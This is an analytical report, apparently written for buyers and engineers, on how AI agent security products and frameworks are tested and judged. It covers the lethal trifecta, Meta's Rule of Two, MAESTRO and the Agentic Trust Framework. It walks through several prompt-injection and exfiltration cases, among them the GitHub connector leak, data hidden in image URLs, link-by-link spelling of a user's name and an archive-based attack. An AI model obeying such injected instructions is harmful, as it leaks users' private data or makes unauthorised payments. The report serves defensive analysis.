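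False alarm rates varied just as widely. Four products blocked none of the 1,452 harmless requests in the main part of the test, while the worst blocked 275, or 19 percent. At that rate, a shop would lose about 190 of every 1,000 genuine customer messages. Vendors seldom mention false alarms in a mapping, because a mapping lists only the attacks a product is meant to stop.

In an earlier test, reported in March, SecureIQLab (2026) gave 12 cloud firewalls security scores ranging from 36.3 to 98.5 percent, although their makers marketed them with similar claims. On average, the products scored 94.3 percent for compliance but only 48.7 percent against attacks disguised to avoid detection. These were conventional firewalls, so the figures don't apply to AI products. But a buyer who compared only the vendors' claims or compliance records could easily have chosen one of the worst firewalls.

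### Who takes part and who pays

SecureIQLab depends less than MITRE does on vendors agreeing to be tested. Its plan for testing AI firewalls allows it to buy a product if the vendor doesn't volunteer. In the August test of web firewalls, only Imperva was formally a participant, a status that gives a vendor certain rights in return for written assurances. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application and API Protection CyberRisk Methodology v5.0* (2026) lists the other 11 vendors, among them Akamai, Cloudflare and Microsoft, as "included", though they may have dealt with the laboratory in other ways. AMTSO also confirmed that the test complied with its standard, which requires laboratories to announce tests publicly, treat products equally and disclose their funding.

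Vendors in the AI firewall test can ask to be left out even after seeing their scores, up to the end of the period for disputing results. SecureIQLab accepts only three reasons: the product is out of scope, it is not yet on general sale, or publication would not serve the public interest. The last reason is vague and could be a loophole, but a vendor that used it would be listed in the report as "Tested, not published", and most readers would probably suspect a poor score.

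SecureIQLab says it paid for these tests itself and that vendors had no influence over them. It earns money afterwards by selling vendors the right to use their results in marketing. *Bridging the Security Intelligence Gap*, on SecureIQLab's website, also offers custom tests under the heading "Elevate Your Brand" and explains that vendors display its badges in their advertising. A vendor is unlikely to pay to advertise a poor score, so the laboratory has a financial reason to design tests in which many products do well. Nothing suggests that it has done so, and a test in which one product scored 36.3 percent is hardly lenient. But MITRE, a non-profit, made its evaluations harder and lost vendors, which a business would find harder to afford.

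The custom tests need more caution than the public ones. Akamai's *2025 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Comparative Vendor Report* (2025), a July comparison of web firewalls from Akamai, AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft, has "Commissioned by: Akamai" on its cover. On the page that promotes the comparison, Akamai calls SecureIQLab an independent third party and says that Akamai "outperformed all other vendors". The measurements may be accurate, but a company that commissions a comparison can choose rivals it expects to beat. SecureIQLab's public test that year also covered other companies, including Barracuda, Check Point and Fortinet.

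F5 has a result closer to what a buyer of AI security needs. TechTarget's *SecureIQ report for F5 WAAP and AI Guardrails solution* (2026) advertises a SecureIQLab evaluation in which F5's web firewall scored 19 percent for language model security alone and 97 percent with the company's AI guardrails added. Testing the same system with and without a product is a good way to measure what the product contributes. The advertisement omits who paid for the evaluation and how many attacks it involved, so a buyer would need the full report to judge the 97 percent score.

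SecureIQLab already has a competitor in NSS Labs (2026), another laboratory in Austin, which released its own method for testing AI protection products in April. In March, NSS Labs had published a guide to the questions buyers should ask about such products, which it developed with Amazon Web Services, F5 and Microsoft. These three companies know the technology well but also sell it, so a buyer might want to add questions they would not have suggested, such as how the product performed against attacks that its maker had not seen before the test.

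## Simon Willison's lethal trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two

Laboratories such as SecureIQLab measure how many attacks a security product stops. Simon Willison argues that for some AI agents no such score is good enough, and that the only safe course is to remove one of the agent's abilities. Willison co-created the popular web framework Django and founded the data tool Datasette, according to the analyst firm RedMonk. He published the argument on his personal blog in June 2025. Within five months, Meta had adapted it into a rule for developers, *The Economist* had used its name, the "lethal trifecta", in a headline, and security vendors were quoting it to sell products.

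### Three abilities

In September 2022, Willison coined "prompt injection" for an attack that other people had discovered, and many readers wrongly guessed that it meant typing a bad prompt into a chatbot. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, explains that he hoped "lethal trifecta" would be misunderstood less often, because people can't guess what the three things are and have to look them up.

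Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists them:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have supplied
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

The argument starts from prompt injection: an agent that can read text from outsiders may follow instructions in that text. If the agent can also read private data and send information out, an attacker can instruct it to fetch the data and send it to them. Nobody knows how to make a model refuse such instructions every time, but the theft requires all three abilities, so removing any one of them prevents it.

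Willison supports this with a list of products that researchers had attacked this way, including ChatGPT, Slack, Google's NotebookLM and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route data could leave by, which removed the third ability. The list shows that the attack works on real products, but not that criminals often use it. In September 2025 Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars this way.

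Users can also assemble the trifecta themselves. The Model Context Protocol encourages them to connect tools from different makers, and three tools that are harmless separately may make an agent dangerous together, which no single vendor can fix. A single tool can also be enough, as Invariant Labs showed with GitHub's official connector. It posted a public request on GitHub asking for a project's author to get more recognition. An agent using the connector read the request, looked through the author's private projects, and published descriptions of them, including one about plans to move to South America.

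### An email assistant

Willison's standard example is an assistant called Marvin that manages someone's inbox. An attacker emails Marvin and asks it to search for "password reset", forward whatever it finds and delete the evidence. Marvin can read the inbox (private data), the attacker can send messages to that inbox (untrusted content), and Marvin can send mail (external communication). The attacker could then use the stolen messages to get into the victim's other accounts.

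Marvin would be useless without access to the inbox, and the inbox normally has to accept email from strangers. Willison therefore thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. Marvin could write drafts for the owner to send.

Even that requires care, because an agent can leak data without sending a message. Suppose Marvin displays an image from the attacker's website and puts a password at the end of the image's address. The owner's computer requests the image, and the attacker reads the password in the website's logs. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. The emails could contain images that leaked data when the user opened them.

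Anthropic had a similar problem with a tool that let Claude read web pages. Claude could not make up web addresses, which was meant to stop it from hiding data in them. But it could follow links on pages it had already opened, so the researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by clicking. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following such links. Removing an ability isn't foolproof either, but engineers can list the ways out of a system and block them one by one, which they can't do with every phrasing of a malicious request.

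### Why 95 percent is a failing grade

Willison is "deeply suspicious" of prompt filters, which are often sold as guardrails. Their makers tend to advertise that they catch 95 percent of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. In his August talk he called 99 percent a failing grade too, adding that if protection against SQL injection failed 1 percent of the time, criminals would have emptied our bank accounts decades ago.

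This is because an attacker who fails can try again, which also undermined Pellory's 97.6 percent block rate. At a 95 percent catch rate, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 independent attempts. Even at 99 percent, reaching those odds takes only 69 attempts.

Real attackers do better than a fixed set of attacks because they learn from each failure. In *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a collection of his posts on the subject, Willison summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers tested 12 published defences against attacks that adapt to the defence. Fixed attacks had never got past Model Armor or PIGuard, but adaptive ones succeeded 90 percent of the time against Model Armor and 71 percent against PIGuard, the sturdiest of the 12. People competing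 for a $20,000 prize fund beat every defence they faced. A catch rate measured on fixed attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well a defence would stop a determined person.

This reasoning depends on the attacker being able to see what happened and try again. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, objected that an attacker who plants instructions on a web page usually can't observe the agents that read it. An agent that does the same job all day, such as taking orders at a drive-through, is much easier to probe. (The site frontpage has a copy of the discussion.) Pellory's refund agent is also easy to probe, because the attacker can check after each email whether the money has arrived.

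Models have also become much harder to fool since Willison wrote the post. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, reports that Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to extract a secret. All of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. If those attempts were a fair sample, the true success rate was probably below 1 in 2,000, far lower than the rate for the filters Willison was criticising. Willison accepts that training is working, but still advises against any system where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

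Anthropic reported in August 2026 that none of 720 attacks had succeeded against auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code that decides which actions to allow. It had commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run the attacks. An Anthropic employee joked that the company should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison replied that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. The 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would have been.

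Later that month the researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80 percent of the time. It tricked the agent into unpacking an archive and then running a harmless-looking program, which loaded a malicious file from the archive. Willison added a reader's correction that this wasn't really prompt injection, because the model never obeyed a hidden instruction. Auto mode may therefore resist prompt injection as well as Anthropic claims, but the attack still runs malicious code on the customer's computer. Rehberger advises isolating the agent and limiting what it can reach.

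### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published on 31 October 2025, credits both Willison's trifecta and an older rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The Chromium rule, which Willison (2025) reproduces in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, lets code combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Chrome's security team generally refuses to approve code that combines all three.

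Meta names three properties of an agent:

- **[A]** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **[B]** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **[C]** It can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, for instance by deleting a file or making a payment. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session. An agent that needs all three should not act on its own, and at a minimum needs human approval or another reliable check. Meta works through the options for an imaginary Email-Bot, which closely resembles Marvin:

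| Property removed | Meta's solution | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | The bot reads only email from trusted senders, such as close friends | An attacker takes over a friend's account |
| B | The bot runs in a test environment with nothing sensitive in it | Very little, but it can't manage a real inbox |
| C | The bot writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The person approves a bad draft |

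An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it could research a question on the open internet, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens the company's internal systems. Any malicious instructions it picked up would still be in its memory, but it could not send out what it found in those systems.

Willison's trifecta covers only data theft. Suppose Pellory's agent could only read complaints and pay refunds, with no access to customer records. The trifecta wouldn't apply because the agent would have no data to leak, but a stranger could still talk it into paying out money. Meta extended the argument to harmful actions by including changes of state.

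The weakest part of Meta's rule is human approval. Meta warns that users may confirm a warning blindly, and Anthropic's August post suggests that most do. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison, says its auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of those commands. The testers were doing a company's exercise and had little of their own to lose, so people with more at stake might do better. Still, a developer who gives an agent all three properties and adds an "approve" button has followed Meta's rule but gained much less safety than it seems to promise.

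### Willison's verdict on Meta's version

Two days after Meta's post, Willison wrote that he liked the rule "*a lot*". He said it neatly solved the trifecta's main shortcoming. He also found it refreshing that another major AI laboratory regarded prompt injection as unsolved and filters as unreliable. After discussing *The Attacker Moves Second*, he called Meta's rule the best practical advice available for building secure agents.

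Willison later changed his mind about one part of Meta's diagram, which showed the rule as three overlapping circles and labelled each overlap between two of them "safe". In an update to his post, he objected to that label for the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state, which can do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems. He also recognized that this was awkward to fix, since an exception for one pair would spoil the simplicity of a "Rule of Two".

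Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied on Hacker News that B was supposed to include access to any sensitive system, whether or not it held private data. An agent without B could write and communicate, but not "with any systems that matter", because it would be working in a sandbox or somewhere else cut off from real operations.

In a separate comment, Ayzenberg thanked Willison for the original idea and called the concerns about the word "safe" "100% valid". He wrote that Meta had intended the rule as a minimum bar, not a sufficient level of security. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Willison added Ayzenberg's explanation to his post, replaced his copy of the diagram and kept a link to the original.

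Ayzenberg's answer rescues the rule, but it depends heavily on how "sensitive" is read. Pellory's engineers might well have taken B to mean customer records and concluded that an agent with only A and C could pay refunds unsupervised. On Ayzenberg's reading, the payment system is sensitive, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. Almost any change worth worrying about then involves a sensitive system, and so counts towards both B and C. This brings the rule close to a stricter principle. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper that Willison admires, argues that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

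"Untrustworthy" is just as hard to define. One Hacker News commenter asked whether a company could trust its own customer database. Willison answered that any data an attacker might be able to enter is untrusted, including data from a web form. The commenter pointed out that this makes any customer database that has ever stored an email untrusted, even though for many companies that database would be their most trusted source.

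Willison's public exchange with Meta led to a correction within days. OWASP's volunteers also argue over wording, but few framework authors have judged a company's adaptation so openly. Not everyone saw the outcome, because the version of *New prompt injection papers* emailed to newsletter subscribers (Willison, 2025) includes his praise but not his objection. He later described the rule on Hacker News as a step forward "purely as a communication tool", which is more modest than "best practical advice".

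### Vendors that cite the trifecta

In *The Lethal Trifecta and How to Defend Against It*, Pearcy (2025), writing for HiddenLayer, an AI security company, describes the three abilities that make up Willison's trifecta. She then recommends HiddenLayer's guardrails, firewall and monitoring, which she says companies can use to "neutralize" the trifecta. These products don't necessarily remove any of the three abilities. HiddenLayer is using Willison's argument to sell the kind of product he warns against in the June post where he makes that argument. Pearcy also attributes to him the sentence "The moment an LLM processes untrusted content, it becomes an attack surface", which isn't in that post, though he may have said it elsewhere.

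Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond the Guardrail Trap* (2025) comes a little closer. The company quotes the trifecta, warns that guardrails alone create a false sense of security and recommends removing unnecessary permissions. But it never tells readers to remove one of the trifecta's three abilities, and it offers its own Prisma AIRS platform as the remedy.

The data company Databricks is more candid. It cites both Willison and Meta, and concedes that removing one of the three properties entirely is the most effective protection. But it says most agents need all three to some degree, and offers nine controls for "hardening" those agents. Many customers would probably agree, since an agent that can't read, access or do anything important isn't very useful.

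Databricks tested one of its controls, a filter, on a few hundred malicious prompts from Nvidia's scanning tool garak, and it cut the attacks' success rate by more than 90 percent. But the prompts were fixed, and the filter for prompt injections was Prompt Guard 2, one of Meta's free tools. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a defence listed as PromptGuard let through 26 percent of fixed attacks and 94 percent of adaptive ones. Databricks' network controls fit Willison's argument much better. They can block every outgoing connection except those to approved destinations, and a customer who chose the destinations carefully could remove the route for sending data out altogether.

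Archestra's *The Lethal Trifecta* follows the argument most closely of the four. Archestra advises giving an agent only two of the three abilities, and sells software that uses fixed rules to tighten an agent's permissions after the agent reads untrusted content. It also sells a "dual LLM" agent, Willison's 2023 name for a design in which one model reads untrusted text and a second, which controls the tools, never sees it. However, Archestra says that removing one ability eliminates "the vulnerability entirely", which is true only of data theft. An agent that reads strangers' messages and writes to an outside database could still wreck the database. Willison found essentially the same mistake in Meta's diagram.

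OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes an optional setting that does what Willison recommends. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request can carry data to an attacker, and switches off some other features completely. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, wrote that the setting "looks really good" because it relies on fixed rules that an attacker's instructions can't override. He added that its existence implies ChatGPT isn't robustly protected without it.

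This is a kind of endorsement, which OWASP would never give. But Willison was judging OpenAI's description of the design, and he doesn't report having attacked it. His assessments are more useful to buyers when he tries a product himself. In October 2025 he tested "Watch Mode" in OpenAI's Atlas browser, which was supposed to pause the agent if the user looked away from a sensitive site, but the agent kept going on GitHub and a banking site.

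### The authority of a blog post

If HiddenLayer misquotes Willison or a vendor claims to have "solved" the trifecta, he can do little more than write another post, because he has no trademark to license and no board to appeal to. OWASP can at least threaten to withdraw permission to use its name.

*The Economist*'s coverage shows how little control Willison has over how others use his term. He gave an interview for its first article, and Willison (2025), in *Why AI systems might never be secure*, praised the result. Within a week the magazine published a second article with "lethal trifecta" in its headline, but this one urged AI engineers to imitate the Victorians, who couldn't trust their iron and so built in spare strength. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, objected that this doesn't work for security, because an attacker will look for the 1 percent of cases that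 fail. The objection is a good one, since the Victorians were guarding against flawed materials, not an attacker. But far more people probably read *The Economist* than his reply.

Coverage in *The Economist* introduced the idea to executives who don't read programmers' blogs, but it provided no new evidence that the idea was right. Meta's adoption counts for more, because Meta wants to build agents and had a commercial reason to play the problem down. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security practitioner's note, welcomed Meta's frankness and said that a few months earlier AI laboratories were still suggesting that prompt injection could be fixed. But Meta's examples are all hypothetical, and it presented no test comparing agents built with and without the rule. It also used the post to promote its own filters as a complement to the rule.

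The trifecta's authority comes mostly from being easy to check. A reader can follow the whole argument in a few minutes without trusting Willison or knowing who sponsors him. Researchers have also kept finding the attacks it predicts, including one against the note-taking service Notion. Willison wrote about that flaw a day after Notion released its new agents.

Vendors can't get a certificate for avoiding the trifecta, but they can state which of the three abilities their agent lacks, and a buyer can test that statement. If Pellory claimed that its agent could send data only to the customer who wrote in, a shop could ask for the list of addresses the agent can contact, then hire someone to try to make the agent send a message to an address that isn't on it.

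## Two frameworks by individual authors at the Cloud Security Alliance

Simon Willison published the lethal trifecta on his own blog, so readers were unlikely to mistake it for an organisation's official position. Ken Huang and Josh Woodruff published their frameworks for AI agents on the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) blog, and other writers now often call both CSA frameworks. That label could mean that CSA hosts the frameworks, that its experts have reviewed them, or that CSA approves of them. CSA has publicly adopted Woodruff's Agentic Trust Framework, which began as a blog post in February 2026. Its support for Huang's MAESTRO, posted a year earlier, is much less formal.

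### MAESTRO's seven layers

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) presents MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome. The framework divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers and lists threats to each, 50 in all. This table applies the layers to Pellory's refund agent, with one of Huang's threats for each.

| Layer | At Pellory | Example of a threat |
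|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The shops and customers who use the agent | Someone manipulates the agent's goals |
| 6. Security and compliance (cuts across the others) | An AI tool that flags suspicious refunds | An attacker corrupts the tool's data so that it misses fraud |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and a refund dashboard | The logs expose private data |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Rented cloud servers | An attacker uses the servers to mine cryptocurrency |
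| 3. Agent frameworks | The code library that connects the model to the refund tool | The library contains malicious code |
| 2. Data operations | Order records and past emails | An attacker plants false text in what the agent looks up |
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave |

Huang's procedure has six steps. Pellory's engineers would sort the agent's parts into the layers, go through the threats for each layer, and then look for attacks that cross layers. For example, a stranger might email a false claim that the shop gives refunds without asking for the goods back. The agent stores the email with past cases in layer 2. A week later it finds the email, treats it as a precedent, and uses the refund tool in layer 7 to pay another customer. An engineer who examined only the filing system or only the refund tool could easily miss the attack.

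The engineers would then rate each threat by likelihood and impact, plan defences against the worst ones, and finally install the defences and keep monitoring the agent. They might cap refunds in ordinary code and keep customers' emails out of the precedents. Huang tells teams to use a risk matrix for the ratings but doesn't supply one, so two teams could easily rank the same threat differently.

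Prompt injection is not among the 50 threats. Huang mentions it later, in a list of common agent designs, as a threat to conversational agents, and recommends input validation and safety filters, the kind of remedy Willison distrusts most. "Agent goal manipulation" in layer 7 comes close to prompt injection, but an inexperienced team could read it without thinking of attacks that arrive by email.

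### What MAESTRO adds to STRIDE

Many engineers already use STRIDE, a Microsoft method that sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). Huang considers it a good starting point but objects that it doesn't cover poisoned training data, unpredictable decisions or groups of interacting agents.

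An engineer who knows STRIDE could object that much of MAESTRO repeats it under new headings. Denial of service appears separately in four of the seven layers, agent impersonation is a form of spoofing, and data poisoning is a form of tampering. A stranger who persuades Pellory's agent by email to make a payment gains powers that only staff should have, which STRIDE calls elevation of privilege.

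Huang presents MAESTRO as an extension of STRIDE and other older methods, so the overlap doesn't contradict him. STRIDE's categories are broad enough to fit almost any attack, which also makes them little help in finding one. For example, the word "tampering" wouldn't remind most people to check who can add text to the agent's past cases, but MAESTRO's Layer 2 might.

MAESTRO is also a lot of work for a small team of developers. Huang criticises two older methods, PASTA and Trike, for being complex, yet a team that followed his lists literally would consider 50 threats, five more that span several layers, and the interactions between layers. He suggests tailoring the lists to the system. Pellory, for example, doesn't sell through a marketplace for agents, so it could drop several of the 13 threats in layer 7. But the developers who most need the lists lack the security experience to know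 which threats they can safely ignore.

Huang doesn't report a trial of MAESTRO. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by giving several teams the same agent with known flaws, asking half to use STRIDE and half to use MAESTRO, and comparing how many flaws each group finds and how long it takes.

### How MAESTRO became a CSA framework

Huang signed the post as a CSA Fellow and co-chair of CSA's AI safety working groups. He invited readers to contribute to MAESTRO but didn't mention a review, licence or owner. He also runs DistributedApps.ai, a training and consulting company that could gain customers if MAESTRO becomes popular. Several OWASP leads have a similar commercial interest in their lists, but those lists go through public review.

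Others soon credited MAESTRO to CSA. *AAGATE* (2025), a paper about a platform for governing agents, describes it as CSA's framework. *Agentic Zero Trust Research Paper v3* (2026), on the website of the security company Cequence, calls it "the CSA MAESTRO threat model" and also credits Woodruff's framework to CSA. Woodruff also puts "CSA" after MAESTRO in a list of resources.

Something similar has happened to Willison. Woodruff (2026) doesn't mention him in *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions*, and reports that Huang spoke of "what he calls the 'lethal trifecta'". The third ability in this version is executing actions, whereas in Willison's it was communicating externally. A reader checking the argument would have trouble finding the original and might not realise that it had changed.

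CSA has since mildly endorsed MAESTRO in its own work. In the summary of *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), a paper on governing agents, CSA says that "frameworks like MAESTRO" identify the risks that other safeguards must address. CSA evidently thinks the method is useful, but the wording allows for alternatives and doesn't imply that anyone has checked Huang's 50 threats. A vendor could avoid confusion by writing that it used "MAESTRO, a method by Ken Huang published on CSA's blog".

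### How an agent earns autonomy

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (Woodruff, 2026) applies zero trust to agents. Zero trust is the security principle that an organisation should not trust any user or system by default and should keep verifying them. The framework applies this principle through five elements, each with a question and five requirements.

| Element | Woodruff's question | What Pellory might do |
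|---|---|---|
| Identity | "Who are you?" | Give the agent its own credentials and a named owner |
| Behaviour | "What are you doing?" | Log every refund and flag unusual ones |
| Data governance | "What are you eating? What are you serving?" | Screen incoming emails and mask personal data in replies |
| Segmentation | "Where can you go?" | Allow only the order search and refund tools, with a cap on refunds |
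| Incident response | "What if you go rogue?" | Let staff stop the agent within a second |

An agent starts with almost no freedom and earns more in stages, which Woodruff names after jobs.

| Level | What the agent may do | Some conditions for reaching the level |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data and report | None, since agents start here |
| Junior | Recommend actions, each of which a person must approve | 2 weeks as an Intern, a vulnerability assessment |
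| Senior | Act within limits and notify people afterwards | 4 weeks as a Junior, over 95% accuracy, a penetration test |
| Principal | Act alone within its area and refer unusual cases to people | 8 weeks as a Senior, over 99% accuracy, adversarial testing |

For each promotion, the agent must pass five "gates": performance, security, business value, a record free of critical incidents, and formal approval. Woodruff lists issuing refunds within limits as an example of Senior work, so Pellory's agent would need at least six weeks before it could refund customers without asking.

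This is a sensible way to introduce an agent, because Pellory can learn from mistakes while they do little damage. But the measure of performance is weaker than it looks, because a manager who approves everything without reading it would give the agent a perfect acceptance rate. Woodruff's promotion table requires 95 percent "accuracy", while the description of the Junior level requires the agent to have 95 percent of its recommendations accepted by people. Managers could easily approve recommendations without reading them, since most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through. Pellory would do better to compare a random sample of refunds with the courier's records.

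A good record is also little evidence of how an agent will handle attacks. An agent could handle honest customers perfectly for months and still obey the first hostile email it receives, and an attacker could wait until after its promotion. Woodruff requires adversarial testing only for Principal agents. A Senior agent needs a penetration test, but he doesn't say whether the testers must try prompt injection. Pellory should require them to try it before the agent pays its first unsupervised refund.

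Attribit ID, whose website reviews several frameworks for security leaders, calls Woodruff's the most operationally complete specification of its kind from outside. It also argues that more careful verification won't solve the underlying problem and that, before verifying an agent, organisations should restrict what it can do, which is close to Willison's position. The criticism is only partly fair, because Woodruff's segmentation element includes limits on each transaction and lists of permitted actions. It applies better to the promotions, which loosen restrictions on an agent because it has behaved well.

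### Who decides that an agent is "Senior"

The organisation that runs an agent judges whether the agent has earned a promotion. The agent's technical and business owners must approve every promotion. Promotions to Senior or above also need the security team's approval, and promotion to Principal needs a risk committee's as well. All of these people could work for Pellory, so if it advertised a "Senior" agent under the framework, the claim would be a self-assessment. Woodruff also offers a free 30-question self-assessment, which he says takes half an hour.

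Organisations that want certification can contact MassiveScale.AI, the consultancy that Woodruff founded and runs. He doesn't say whether it certifies people, agents or whole companies, or what requirements they must meet. The consultancy also sells help with implementing the framework, so it could be assessing its own work if a client bought both services.

Woodruff's main evidence that the stages work is the experience of an unnamed healthcare IT team. The team's agent spent two weeks as an Intern and four as a Junior, and people approved over 95 percent of its recommendations unchanged. His account ends before the agent had acted without approval.

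### From blog post to "flagship" specification

In February 2026, CSA served mainly as the framework's host. Woodruff recalls in his newsletter, *Microsoft Cited My AI Security Framework*, that the framework was then "a blog post on the Cloud Security Alliance website", without a press release. He was a CSA Research Fellow and co-chair of its Zero Trust Working Group, but he doesn't mention a CSA review before publication, and the master copy was in his company's GitHub account.

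Publication on CSA's website does not show that CSA reviewed a document. CSA also publishes AI-assisted research notes, which are labeled as having had no official CSA review. Blog posts have no such label, so readers have to notice the author's name and judge for themselves whether CSA reviewed the post.

On 29 April, in *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), CSA announced an agreement with Woodruff to transfer "stewardship" of the framework to the CSAI Foundation, a non-profit that CSA had launched for AI security. Woodruff would continue to lead the framework's development. In *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), published the same day, CSA's chief executive, Jim Reavis, called the framework one of two "flagship specifications" in a CSAI programme. Because he heads CSA, this is a clear endorsement of the framework, though not of any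 product that follows it.

It is less clear what CSA received. It called the deal an "acquisition" in the same press release, but the framework already had an open licence, so anyone could reuse the text. Ramel (2026), in *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push*, points out that CSA disclosed no financial terms and didn't say whether the licence, governance or contribution process would change. Three weeks later, a vendor that had joined the framework's "ecosystem" was still linking to the repository in MassiveScale.AI's account.

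In June, CSA released its paper on combining the framework with its own approach to governing agents, and labeled it "Open Peer Review". The label applies to CSA's paper and doesn't show that reviewers have examined Woodruff's 25 requirements or his promotion thresholds. CSA could easily publish the names of any reviewers and their main objections, which would help readers more than the word "flagship" does.

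### Did Microsoft build its toolkit to the framework?

Woodruff often cites Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the free package that intercepts agents' actions, as proof that his framework meets a real need. But his descriptions of the connection are hard to reconcile. In his April post on CSA's blog, he says that two organisations, one of them a team at Microsoft, built implementations "against the spec" within 30 days. He repeats this in his newsletter, but elsewhere in it he says only that the tools "reference" the spec. *Ecosystem & Implementations*, on the framework's website, claims that the toolkit "independently validates" the framework's five elements.

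The toolkit's resemblance to Woodruff's design is independent evidence that the design is right only if Microsoft's engineers reached it on their own, in which case they didn't build the toolkit to his specification.

In its launch announcement of 2 April, however, Microsoft says the toolkit's design draws on operating systems, the software that manages traffic between parts of large applications, and methods for keeping online services running. It maps the toolkit to OWASP's list and mentions working with OWASP, CoSAI and the LF AI & Data Foundation. It doesn't mention CSA or Woodruff's framework.

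The framework does appear in the toolkit's documentation, where the menu beside Microsoft's *Changelog* lists it as one of about a dozen compliance mappings, including others for NIST, ISO and SOC 2. Microsoft labels its mapping, *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026), a self-assessment. It dates from April and uses version 0.9.0 of the framework.

Microsoft reports that the toolkit addresses all 25 requirements, 18 fully and seven partly, but its item-by-item ratings include only six partial ones. The seventh may be a weakness in the toolkit's .NET version, which Microsoft adds to its summary of gaps without linking it to a requirement. Microsoft concludes that the toolkit meets all 25 compulsory requirements for the Senior level, so it must be counting partial answers as passes. One partial answer concerns the protection of personal data, where the toolkit only searches for known text patterns.

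Even a "fully met" rating can mean little. Woodruff's requirement on injection asks for detection of hostile prompts, and Microsoft rates it fully met because the toolkit has a detector with more than 12 patterns. Yet Microsoft lists a gap in detecting indirect injection among the toolkit's known limitations.

The toolkit also can't be "Senior" in Woodruff's sense, because an agent reaches that level through four weeks of supervised work, a penetration test and approval from the people responsible for it. Microsoft can supply features that a Senior agent needs, but each customer's agent would still have to complete those steps.

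The website supports its claim of "validation" by pairing five of the toolkit's packages with the five elements. For example, it pairs data governance with the Agent Compliance package, but Microsoft's own assessment places most of the data governance features in Agent OS, which the website pairs with behaviour. Almost any broad security product would have features that fit headings as general as "identity" and "incident response", so a loose match is weak evidence for the five-part design.

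Microsoft's engineers took the framework seriously. Woodruff reports that they sent CSA's Zero Trust Working Group a formal proposal with three additions: checks on how agents delegate authority, an inventory of the components behind a model, and a method for calculating trust scores. The simplest explanation is that they compared the framework with a toolkit based on older ideas and saw ways to improve both. The toolkit's public code history could help test this, since any main feature that existed before 2 February 2026 can't have come from Woodruff's post.

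Woodruff, too, endorses the toolkit only with reservations. In his newsletter he says it won't detect a decline in an agent's accuracy from one week to the next. Microsoft's assessment largely supports him. The toolkit can compare an agent's behaviour with what is normal for that agent, but it keeps the record of normal behaviour only in temporary memory.

### The other adopters

Berlin AI Labs' account agrees better with Woodruff's. Gopal Yami's *Implementing the Agentic Trust Framework* says that the specification came without working code, so the company decided to write some. It describes 12 services, although its table lists 11, and reports that the code passes all 25 of the company's own tests.

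Woodruff's February post sets out five gates for promoting an agent. Yami says that Woodruff doesn't define how an agent earns promotion and that Berlin AI Labs built five gates to fill the gap, but those gates match the ones in Woodruff's post. The company's sample code also lets an agent through the performance gate with just over 90 percent accuracy, below Woodruff's thresholds for both Senior and Principal. An agent could therefore earn a promotion under the "reference implementation" that Woodruff's rules would not allow.

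MolTrust (2026), which sells identity and authorisation technology for agents, announced in May that it had joined the framework's ecosystem and was "listed as an ecosystem adopter", citing Issue #14 in the framework's GitHub repository. A GitHub issue is a public message that any user can normally post. A June copy of the ecosystem page lists only Microsoft and Berlin AI Labs.

MolTrust matches its products to three of the five elements. It lists the five as identity, behaviour, segmentation, monitoring and audit, leaving out data governance and incident response. MolTrust also claims "independent regulatory validation" because, on the day its entry went live, Singapore published guidance recommending that agents have verifiable identities and limited permissions. Many other products could make the same claim, and the guidance doesn't approve any of them for following its recommendations.

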